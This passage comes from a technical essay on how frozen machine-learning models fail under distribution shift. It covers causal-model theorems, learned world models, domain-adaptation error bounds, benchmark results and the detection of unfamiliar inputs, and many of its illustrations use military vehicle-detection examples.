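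In the second world the program sends no patrol even at q = 1, so the outsider guarantees a vehicle instead of removing vehicles. The decision then flips at q = 0.8, which gives p = 0.5. Repeating the procedure with all tracks blocked gives probabilities of 0.2 in the first world and 0.5 in the second. Tracks change the probability of a vehicle only in the first world, so X causes Y only there. For larger networks, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works back to their causes, then to the causes of those.

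The theorem needs strong assumptions. The most important for a frozen model is that the agent receives a description of the shift, whereas a deployed detector is normally not told that anything has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that being told makes the task easier, so coping without that information requires at least as much knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to require only part of the causal model. Even a small regret can also hide weak causal links.

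The theorem also assumes that each variable has finitely many values and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. It excludes a negligible set of finely balanced cases in which effects cancel out. It doesn't cover shifts that introduce entirely new variables, or decisions that alter the environment, so it doesn't apply to most robots. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this last restriction in 2025.

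The result is about the information in an agent's choices and doesn't establish how the agent works internally. The causal model could also be recovered from a giant table listing the best decision for every possible shift. Even so, the standard is far more demanding than the 1970 one. The recovered probabilities have to match the real ones, and a regulator that always did nothing would fail.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data are consistent with either direction of cause, no method can learn the direction from them without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from changed places can sometimes show the direction. Suppose an army moves vehicles into every patch of a region. Tracks would then appear in 80% of the pictures of that region if vehicles cause tracks, but in only 50% if they do not. This works only if someone knows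 that the vehicles were what changed.

### Agents with many goals

A frozen robot may face new goals even if its environment stays the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what the robot must have learned to achieve them. "World model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them. Richens, Abel and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

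The result covers an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in order, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The agent's choices then determine every one of these probabilities, written P for short, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.05 if it can handle 201. The relative error can be large for rare events, so an agent may perform well while knowing little about them.

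The proof again uses the point where an agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot has to push a door 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two results. Either at most 30 pushes open the door, or more than 30 do. A competent robot picks the likelier result, so varying the number 30 until its choice changes reveals roughly how often a push opens the door. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though their agent failed completely at some goals.

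An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work next, and ranking the actions does not reveal their probabilities. The theorem also assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change and whose state the agent fully observes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to partly observed environments and to agents that sometimes act at random.

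Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to show that coping with shifts requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A robot can plan for any goal if it can predict what follows each action. If two things always change together, it can make those predictions without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know this only when something outside its control changes one of them, as the engineers did in the forest.

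### Adapting through memory

A frozen model can make up for some missing knowledge by remembering what has happened since it was switched on. In the forest, a vehicle on a newly cleared track is 1.6 times as likely in the first world as in the second (0.8 / 0.5), and an empty track is 0.4 times as likely (0.2 / 0.5). If vehicles appear on eight of the first ten new tracks, the odds in favour of the first world rise by a factor of about 7 (1.6⁸ × 0.4²). The model can use a fixed rule to do this calculation and send patrols accordingly.

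Yamin and colleagues proved that some such record is unavoidable when nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions at the same place for the same goal, and every good policy passes through that place. The agent chooses its action from its memory and its goal. If its memory had the same contents in both environments, or the same mixture of possible contents, it would act the same way in both and fail in at least one. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must therefore have different memories at that place. The closer its performance is to the best possible, the less the two sets of memories can overlap.

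The researchers tested this in ForkWorld, a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the cases the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one. They trained each kind of agent eight times. Agents without memory reached the correct end in 19% of tests. They would have achieved 50% by always committing to an arm, but many wavered at the fork. Agents that could see their last three steps succeeded 88% of the time, and agents with a learned memory 75% to 78%. A memoryless agent that received the state of the controls as an extra input always succeeded.

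Agents with a learned memory reached only 78% even with that extra input, so much of their shortfall probably comes from difficulty in training rather than missing information. More direct evidence comes from a simple classifier trained to predict from the agents' internal representations whether the controls were swapped. The classifier did no better than chance for any agent on the first visit to the fork. After the agent had tried an arm and returned, it was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for those without.

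A four-legged robot used the same principle outdoors. In *RMA* (2021), Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained a walking policy entirely in simulation while varying the friction of the ground, the robot's load and the strength of its motors. A second network learned to estimate the combined effect of these conditions from about half a second of the robot's recent movements and commands. Both networks were frozen on the real robot. When the ground became slippery, the legs responded differently to the same commands, so the estimate changed and the policy adjusted the gait. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass.

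Both systems had practised adjusting during training, the ForkWorld agents with normal and swapped controls and the walking policy with many levels of friction. If "up" instead moved a ForkWorld agent backwards, its memory would record the unexpected movement, but its training would not have prepared it to respond well. Memory also helps only if it records informative experience. The robot detects every slip within a fraction of a second, whereas a drone that labels a decoy as a tank may never receive any sign of its mistake.

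### Environments larger than the model

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and Its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers cannot, in general, prepare an agent by varying everything in training that might change later, because the environment is often many orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent observes only a small part of it and cannot store the right action for every situation. Any fixed solution is therefore a compromise. An agent that keeps learning can use its limited capacity for the situation it is in, which is one of the arguments for continual learning. Larger computers may not remove the problem, because the agent's environment also contains other computers, which become larger too.

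Knowledge can be compact, so size alone does not decide the matter. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, far too many to list. But if each fact has at most three direct causes, a causal model of all hundred needs no more than 800 probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that a useful world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Choosing what to leave out is risky, however. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in the one fact that determines which action is safe.

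A more direct reply is that many machines work in small, simple environments. If an environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change and the agent observes everything, then some fixed policy is optimal, and learning during operation cannot improve on it. A robot arm in a fenced cell with constant lighting and a fixed list of parts comes close to meeting these conditions. The argument can still hold when some variation is hidden, provided it comes from a known list, because a frozen policy with memory can use past observations to identify which case applies.

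Richens and colleagues take a position between the two. They expect reliable long-term performance only in "solvable" domains, where developers can feasibly learn how the environment works, and think agents elsewhere will need some learning during operation. Whether a frozen model is enough then depends largely on whether the operator can limit changes in the environment. A factory owner can replace a failing lamp and reject unfamiliar parts, but an army has no such control over the forest or its enemy's vehicles.

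### Learned world models under shift

Even a very small world is difficult for a model if training did not cover its variations. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which a small pusher must move a T-shaped block into a target position. Each model turns the camera image into a representation and predicts how an action will change it. A planner then tries many sequences of actions inside the model and carries out the one the model predicts will end closest to the goal. The researchers changed one feature of the scene at a time and measured how often the plans succeeded.

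| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Size of the pusher | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Size of the block | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

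Changing the background colour reduced the success of two models from about 51% to 6%, although the colour has no effect on how a block moves. In a correct causal model, colour would not influence motion, so these systems had not learned one that their planners could use. The new colours may have disrupted the models' representations before prediction began. Failures with a new block shape are less surprising, because shape does alter the physics. But PLDM planned as well as before with a differently shaped pusher, and DINO-WM, which uses an image network pretrained on a broad collection, lost little when the pusher or the block changed colour, though its success rate was lower to begin with.

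The same three models had succeeded in 94%, 78% and 92% of attempts in a separate test under conditions close to their training data. The scores in the first row are already much lower, so that row is the baseline for measuring the effect of each change. These are small research models tested in a simulator, and larger ones with more varied training may do better.

Maes and colleagues also checked whether they could use prediction error to tell which plans would fail. They ran 256 attempts in each of four settings, from the training data to scenes with every feature changed. LeWM's predictions became less accurate as the scenes became less familiar. Within each setting, however, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so the size of the error alone was not a reliable sign of which plans would fail. PLDM showed the same pattern.

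## How changed conditions turn into errors

Two of the block-pushing models' success rates fell by more than half when only the background colour changed, yet one of these models planned as well as before with a differently shaped pusher. The size of a visual change is a poor guide to how many extra errors a frozen model will make. That number depends more on which inputs the model already gets wrong and whether the correct answers have changed. Learning theorists have worked out how much of this can be known without labels from the new environment.

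### A bound on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a widely used result about models that sort inputs into two categories, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle". Let H be the set of models that a training program can choose from. Then for every model f in H,

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

R(f, P) is again the model's error rate under the training distribution, which an ordinary test set measures, and R(f, Q) is its error rate under the deployment distribution.

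The second term compares the inputs in the two places. Take any two models h and h′ in H and record how often they disagree with each other in each place. Half the divergence d is the largest difference between these two rates that any pair in H can produce:

½ d(P, Q) = largest value of | P(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − Q(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) |

If every model in H ignores colour, a change of colour adds nothing to d, however striking it looks to a person.

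The last term, λ, is the error of the best single rule for both places:

λ = smallest value of R(h, P) + R(h, Q) for any h in H

To prove the bound, let h\* be the best single rule. In the new place, f can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where f and h\* disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½ d higher than in the old place. In the old place, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. With a test error of 2%, a half-divergence of 5% and a λ of 3%, the model errs on at most 10% of inputs in the new place.

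Engineers can estimate d without labels by mixing equal numbers of pictures from both places and training a second classifier to tell where each one came from. If the best such classifier is wrong on a share e of the pictures, then ½ d = 1 − 2e. Strictly, the classifier must work by flagging inputs on which two models in H disagree. If it can only guess, ½ d is zero. If it errs on 10% of the pictures, ½ d is 0.8, and the bound then allows an error rate above 80%, which is almost no guarantee. Desert and snow are easy to tell apart, so the bound will often be this loose when a detector moves from one to the other. The detector may still do well, because the bound is only an upper limit.

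The term λ is harder to obtain because R(h, Q) depends on the correct answers in the new place. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which everything measurable without those answers looks reassuring. In a numerical version, a sensor gives readings between 0 and 1, and each model in H reports "target" below some threshold and "no target" above it. The training readings are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all correctly labelled "no target". The deployment readings are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, all targets.

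No reading has two different correct answers, so this is a covariate shift. The two sets of readings interleave so finely that d is close to zero. A model that always reports "no target" makes no errors in training, but it is wrong about every deployment reading, and λ is close to 1. If the deployment readings were all harmless instead, the same model would make no errors, but the unlabelled data would be identical, so only labels can separate the two cases. The paper proves more generally that, without labels from the new place, no method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift just because d is small or just because λ is small.

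Some training methods try to reduce d by building a representation from which a classifier can't tell the two places apart. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that this can increase λ. For instance, white paint might mark army trucks in the north and delivery vans in the desert. A detector then needs information about its location, which such a representation has removed.

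### Rarer targets and unknown objects

A change in how common the categories are can make a detector's reports much less reliable, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 5% of other objects. The table shows its results for 10,000 objects in two places.

| | 20% of objects are targets | 1% of objects are targets |
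|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 1,900 | 95 |
| Targets missed | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Share of detections that are right | 83% | 16% |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 5% |

The detector handles each kind of object equally well in both locations, but the second has so many harmless objects that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the targets. An operator who learned to trust the detector in the first location would now face about five false alarms for every real target, and could not tell this from the overall error rate.

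If nothing else has changed, operators can work out the new share of targets, π, from the share of objects that the detector flags, r:

r = 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π), so π = (r − 0.05) / 0.90

If a detector flags 95% of targets and 5% of other objects, its operators can estimate the share of targets from the share of objects it flags. A flag rate of 23% implies that 20% of objects are targets, and a rate of 5.9% implies 1%. The operators can then require a higher score before they act on a report. When targets are rare, however, a small change in the false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. If 1% of objects are targets and the false-alarm rate also rises from 5% to 6% in the new place, the detector flags 6.9% of objects, and the operators would estimate that 2.1% are targets, about twice the true share.

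Objects from a novel class can make a detector's reports less reliable in a similar way. Suppose tanks make up 5% of objects and the detector recognises 95% of them. A new uncrewed vehicle then appears, makes up 10% of objects, and looks enough like a tank that the detector reports 80% of them as tanks. Even with no other false alarms, only 37% of its tank reports are now correct, although it still recognises 95% of real tanks. If the bound is extended to several categories, λ is at least 10%, because none of the old categories fits the new vehicles. The developers have to add a category to reduce it.

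### The same task in new places

In a covariate shift, the correct answer to each input stays the same, and so does the frozen model's answer. Its chance of being wrong about a particular input x, written err(x), cannot change either. The difference in error rates comes entirely from how often each input occurs:

R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = sum over all x of [Q(x) − P(x)] × err(x)

The model does worse if the inputs it tends to get wrong become more common. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) provides ten data sets for measuring how much worse models do under shifts that arise in real applications. The table gives five of its results for models with ordinary training. The scores are percentages, except for the animal score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications on a scale up to 100.

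| Task | New conditions | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap pictures | Other cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find tumours in tissue samples | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat in pictures of fields | Another continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Complete computer code | Other software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Recognise toxic comments | The worst-served demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |

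The task may be harder in a new place for any model, so a lower score there does not prove that the move caused the errors. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. Where possible, Koh and colleagues therefore tested two models on the same new pictures, including one model that had trained partly on pictures from the new place. The wheat scores come from such a comparison.

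In records of police stops in New York City, a model that predicted which pedestrians carried illegal weapons was much less precise in the Bronx than in Manhattan. Training it on Bronx stops alone did not help, so the records probably contained too little information for better predictions there.

Koh and colleagues chose shifts that caused large losses, so their results overstate the effect of a typical change. They also tried three training methods designed for distribution shift. These methods did not generally improve on ordinary training, although one raised accuracy on comments about the group with the worst results from 56% to 70%.

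For several years, another finding suggested a simple way to choose a model for new conditions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared each one's accuracy in old and new conditions. On many shifts, the results lay close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for instance, a model with 90% accuracy in the old conditions has 78% in the new ones, and a model with 98% has 94%. Larger models, longer training and more data from the same source moved the results along the line but did not shift the line itself. A developer could then pick the model with the best ordinary test score, although finding a and b still took labels from the new place.

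The tumour data were a clear exception. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on samples from the new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same pattern in their image classifiers.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give further reason for caution, arguing in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line can result from averaging over very different pictures. In widely used benchmarks, they found coherent groups of test examples for which the line breaks down. For example, if a better model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on four-fifths of the new pictures but lowers it from 70% to 50% on the rest, average accuracy in the new place still rises from 78% to 82%, which hides the drop in the smaller group.

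*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and others, finds that many benchmarks leave out the shifts that make shortcuts cause errors. In the earlier calculation with shape and background, the detector that was more accurate before such a shift was less accurate after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can also make models with higher accuracy before a shift less accurate after it. An ordinary test score is therefore reasonable evidence about mild shifts, but the model with the higher score may be the worse choice when a shortcut stops working.

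### What broad pretraining changes

Miller and colleagues found mixed results from pretraining on a broad collection, which should help by making fewer deployment conditions new to the model. On satellite pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line relating old accuracy to new accuracy as models trained only on the task. Pretraining could improve accuracy in both old and new conditions, but it did not reduce the drop expected for a given old accuracy. On camera-trap pictures, pretrained models followed a different line. On tumour pictures, pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital easier to predict.

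Models have since been trained on far larger collections, and some older tests of shift are now too easy for them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP scores highly on standard shift benchmarks without any training on their tasks, but the paper suggests that its pretraining data may have included similar or identical pictures. If so, the scores show that CLIP performs well under those conditions but are weaker evidence of how it performs under new ones. According to Zhao, developers of large models rarely know exactly what the pretraining data covers, so they can't easily tell which deployment conditions are new.

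Even large pretrained models perform worse on unfamiliar data, as Gairola and colleagues found with unusual combinations of objects. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also reports a drop for text. It tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including one built on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, by leaving one data set at a time out of training. The Llama classifier scored 8.4 points lower on the left-out data sets than on familiar ones.

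Seven standard remedies changed the results on left-out data by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, though the researchers did not tune them exhaustively. The worst result came from deleting the parts of the representation that identified which data set a prompt came from. Those parts overlapped with the evidence of malice, so deleting them removed useful information too. Zhao describes this danger for methods that hide where an input came from.

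These results come from different tasks and do not give a general estimate of how much pretraining helps. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Pretraining probably helps least with sensors and objects that are rare in public data, because the pretraining data then contains few examples like those the model will process in deployment.

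### Decline over time

Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs. The divergence d is then zero, and the drift affects the bound only through λ. Suppose an army takes over 30% of the civilian trucks in a region without repainting them. A detector that labeled 98% of the region's civilian trucks correctly before the takeover now labels about 69% of the same trucks correctly, although its score for each picture is unchanged.

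Retraining on current labels would barely help at this point, because "civilian truck" is still the best guess and is right 70% of the time. If the army takes 60% of the trucks, the frozen detector is right only about 40% of the time, while a retrained one would switch to "military truck" and be right 60% of the time. To do better than 60%, either detector would need information that the pictures do not contain.

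Tamang and colleagues give the civilian example of models that predict electricity demand from the time of use, temperature and humidity. As households install solar panels, demand on the grid can change even at the same hour and in the same weather, but a model trained on old records will still predict the old level.

One WILDS task is to classify land use from satellite pictures. Researchers trained models on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on pictures from 2016 to 2018. In the region with the worst results, accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for models whose training data included some of the later pictures. Training only on the older pictures thus lowered accuracy there by about 16 points. Much of this loss is probably due to covariate shift, since the land and buildings changed over the years while the categories stayed the same. Accuracy also varied widely between regions,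 which the average does not show. In one example, it was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

Time by itself does not determine the size of the loss. Koh and colleagues also trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013. It correctly predicted 76.0% of ratings from 2014 to 2018. A model trained on the later years was at most 1.1 percentage points more accurate in any of those years.

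A language model's training text ends on some date, and the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change the following week. The question stays the same, so a frozen model with no other information gives the old name. Zhao lists new laws and new programming interfaces among the changes that affect language models in use. An outdated model may cite a repealed rule or write code that calls a function the software no longer has.

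Putting today's date in the question changes the kind of shift. The correct answer to a dated question stays the same, but the model now receives questions about dates its training text never covered. It may indicate that its information is old, but its weights still do not contain the new name. A search tool can supply the name by adding a current news report to the prompt, though the answer then depends on what the search returns. Zhao compares the examples in a prompt to a tiny data set from the new conditions, which can mislead the model if the examples are unrepresentative or ambiguous.

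### Changes that do no harm

The sum for covariate shift also explains why many changes are harmless. If the inputs that become more common are no harder for the model than those that become rarer, its error rate does not rise, even if a classifier could tell inputs from the two places apart perfectly.

Koh and colleagues left out of their benchmark several cases in which changed conditions lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all. One model identified which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in pictures taken from vehicles. It was trained on pictures from New York and was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% in California. In a second test, about half the training pictures were taken in the daytime and half at other times. Accuracy was 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on pictures taken only at the other times.

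Other researchers found that night pictures did reduce performance when a model had to draw a box around each object or trace its outline. To explain why the effect of lighting can depend on the task, Koh and colleagues suggest that tail lights are enough to show that a car is present but reveal little about where its edges are.

A change in conditions is less likely to cause errors if the model was trained on varied data. Koh and colleagues trained one model on Amazon reviews of books alone and another on reviews of four kinds of product, including books. On reviews of car products, which were in neither training set, the first model's accuracy was 76.5% and the second's was 78.9%.

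A model can also become less accurate without affecting what anyone does. A drone that keeps away from all vehicles behaves the same even if it confuses civilian trucks with military ones. In the forest example, a patrol was worth sending if the probability of a vehicle was above 0.6. If that probability fell from 0.8 to 0.7, sending a patrol would still be correct, but at 0.5 it would be a mistake.

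All of these calculations assume that the model's behavior doesn't affect the inputs it receives. That assumption fails when an opponent looks for inputs the model gets wrong, or when a robot's mistakes determine what it sees next.

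## Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs, and how far such inputs can be detected

Frozen models are often highly confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, partly because of the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Many of their errors would do less harm if they came with low confidence, because operators could then set those answers aside.

### A choice among known categories

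The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. If there are K categories with logits f₁ to f_K, the softmax function gives category k the probability

p_k = exp(f_k) / [ exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K) ]

The denominator sums over only the known categories, so their probabilities always add up to 1. An object from a novel class therefore has to receive a known label. With four categories, the most probable label always has a probability of at least 25%.

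Softmax probabilities also don't depend on the overall level of the logits. Suppose the vehicle detector gives a picture of a tank the logits 2 for civilian truck, 4 for military truck, 9 for tank and 1 for no vehicle. The probability of "tank" is then 99.2%. A small uncrewed tracked vehicle fits all the categories less well, so its logits are each lower by 8, at −6, −4, 1 and −7. The top and bottom of the softmax fraction shrink by the same factor, so the probability of "tank" is again 99.2%. This probability depends only on how much better "tank" fits than the other labels, so it can be high even when "tank" fits poorly.

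*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gave early examples from image networks, including a picture of rocks labelled "baseball". Rejecting low-probability answers helped somewhat, but only a small fraction of unknown objects had low probabilities. The paper's alternative to softmax, OpenMax, adds an output for "unknown". It uses the pattern of scores across all categories, since a real hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks and of whales. It stores the average pattern for each category and moves probability to "unknown" when a new picture's pattern is unusually far from that average. An unfamiliar species of shark can still pass, because its pattern may be close to that of a known one.

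### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, assign almost 100% confidence to one class for nearly any input if that input is scaled up far enough. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

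Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and there are finitely many of them, the path eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, each logit follows a straight line:

f_k(αx) = m_k × α + a_k

As α grows, the gap between the score of the category with the largest slope m_k and the other scores grows without limit, so that category's probability approaches 1. With two categories, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, and equal constants, the confidence is 88% at α = 10 and above 99.99% at α = 50. The proof requires a unique largest slope, which exists for almost every direction unless two categories have identical slopes throughout a region.

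Dividing all logits by a fixed number called the temperature, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. With a temperature of 5, an input has to be about five times as far away to reach the same confidence. Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. In these networks, each training example's contribution to the logits fades with distance, so the logits approach zero and the probabilities become equal far from all the examples.

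The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their classifiers were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence, depending on the classifier.

They also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same categories and 80% on pictures of house numbers. Training it to be unsure about noise images, including versions altered to raise its confidence as much as possible, lowered the figure for house numbers to 26% without making it less accurate on the original ten categories. But its average confidence on photographs from 100 other categories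 was 76% both before and after, so training on noise may do little to lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar objects.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported more reassuring results in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As pictures and texts became less like the training data, the networks' outputs usually moved towards the best guess possible without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, this guess assigns each category a probability equal to its share of the training labels. They found this across eight data sets, with shifts including added noise, sketches in place of photographs and reviews by different customers.

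Their explanation starts from what a layer does. It multiplies the incoming representation φ by its weights W and adds fixed numbers b, called biases:

Wφ + b

Training shapes the weights to respond to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so Wφ shrinks as the input passes through the layers, until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage on rotated digits and noisy photographs. They also calculated that the networks' output would be close to the constant guess if a late representation were all zeros.

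A constant guess is cautious only if the training categories are reasonably balanced. If 60% of the desert pictures show no vehicle, the detector's answer for a strange object drifts towards "no vehicle" with 60% confidence. If 97% show no vehicle, the confidence drifts towards 97%, and the detector confidently misses the object.

The drift also has exceptions. One network's estimates of people's ages moved towards its constant guess when the researchers blurred the faces, but moved away from it, to higher ages, when they added speckled noise. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can evidently contain a lot of a feature that the network relies on.

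Both results can hold because they concern different inputs. In the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the input grows without limit, so Wφ eventually outweighs the biases however poorly the input matches the weights. A blurred or snowy picture has the same range of brightness as any other, so its values are not large enough to make up for the weak match. The analysis by Kang and colleagues also covers only inputs of limited size. The drift toward the constant guess is also only a tendency, and it can stop far short of that guess. The photograph classifier was less confident about house numbers than about familiar objects, but its average confidence of 80% was still far above the 10% of an even guess among ten categories.

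### From a score to an alarm

If confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs, engineers can try to use it to detect them. They compute a score for how familiar an input appears, choose a threshold, and program the system to raise an alarm when the score is below it. Several scores use only the logits, and they can give conflicting results for the tank and the uncrewed vehicle from the softmax example.

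| Score | Calculation | Tank | Uncrewed vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Largest p_k | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Maximum logit | Largest f_k | 9 | 1 |
| Energy, with its sign reversed | ln[ exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K) ] | 9.01 | 1.01 |

Here the maximum logit and the energy distinguish the two objects, while the maximum probability does not. In practice, neither kind of score is always better. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the maximum logit had done better in earlier work. In larger tests in 2025, the maximum probability often did better.

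Other scores measure how far an input's representation is from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance uses the average representation μ_c of each category c and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together within categories:

distance = smallest value over c of (φ(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Dividing by the variation means that a deviation counts for more in a feature that is normally steady.

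Engineers can set the detector's threshold using only familiar pictures, for instance so that 95% of them pass. The false-alarm rate then stays at 5% only while familiar pictures look the same as before. After the first snowfall, the detector may flag almost every picture, including those the model would classify correctly.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

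An operator also needs to know how the detector performs at a particular threshold. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of novel ones. Many papers report "FPR@95", which sounds similar but is the share of novel inputs that pass unnoticed when 95% of familiar ones pass. For the photograph classifier tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 0.85, yet 78% of the house numbers passed at a threshold that let through 95% of the familiar photographs.

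### When novel inputs are rare

When novel inputs are rare, most alarms are false for the same reason as most reports of rare targets. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and the detector catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

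Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

This problem doesn't show up on benchmarks. According to Enevoldsen and colleagues, the usual test set contains equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, and on such a set 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The problem doesn't show up in the AUROC either, because the AUROC does not depend on how common novel inputs are.

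Requiring several alarms in a row can help. If the detector's errors in successive pictures were independent, requiring three would reduce the false alarm rate to 0.0125% and the detection rate to about 86%, and 87% of the remaining alarms would be real. But a familiar type of truck with an odd paint job is likely to trigger an alarm in every picture, so the actual gain is smaller.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar objects

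In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that scores such as the maximum logit mainly detect the absence of familiar features. A network trained on trucks and tanks has learned to respond to wheels, cabs, tracks and turrets. An unknown object usually has fewer of these, so its logits are lower even if the network detects nothing new about it.

The hypothesis predicts several kinds of mistake. Dust that hides half of a familiar truck removes familiar features and can cause a false alarm. A familiar truck in the same picture as an unknown vehicle can keep the score high, so the unknown vehicle goes unnoticed. An unknown vehicle with tracks and a turret is likely to pass as a tank. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for this last problem, in which novel categories very similar to known ones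 tend to receive a known label with high confidence.

Kang and colleagues' finding that signals shrink fits the hypothesis, but other results are mixed. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) note in *COSTARR* that some studies found smaller representations for unknown objects and others found larger ones, with no consistent pattern across categories.

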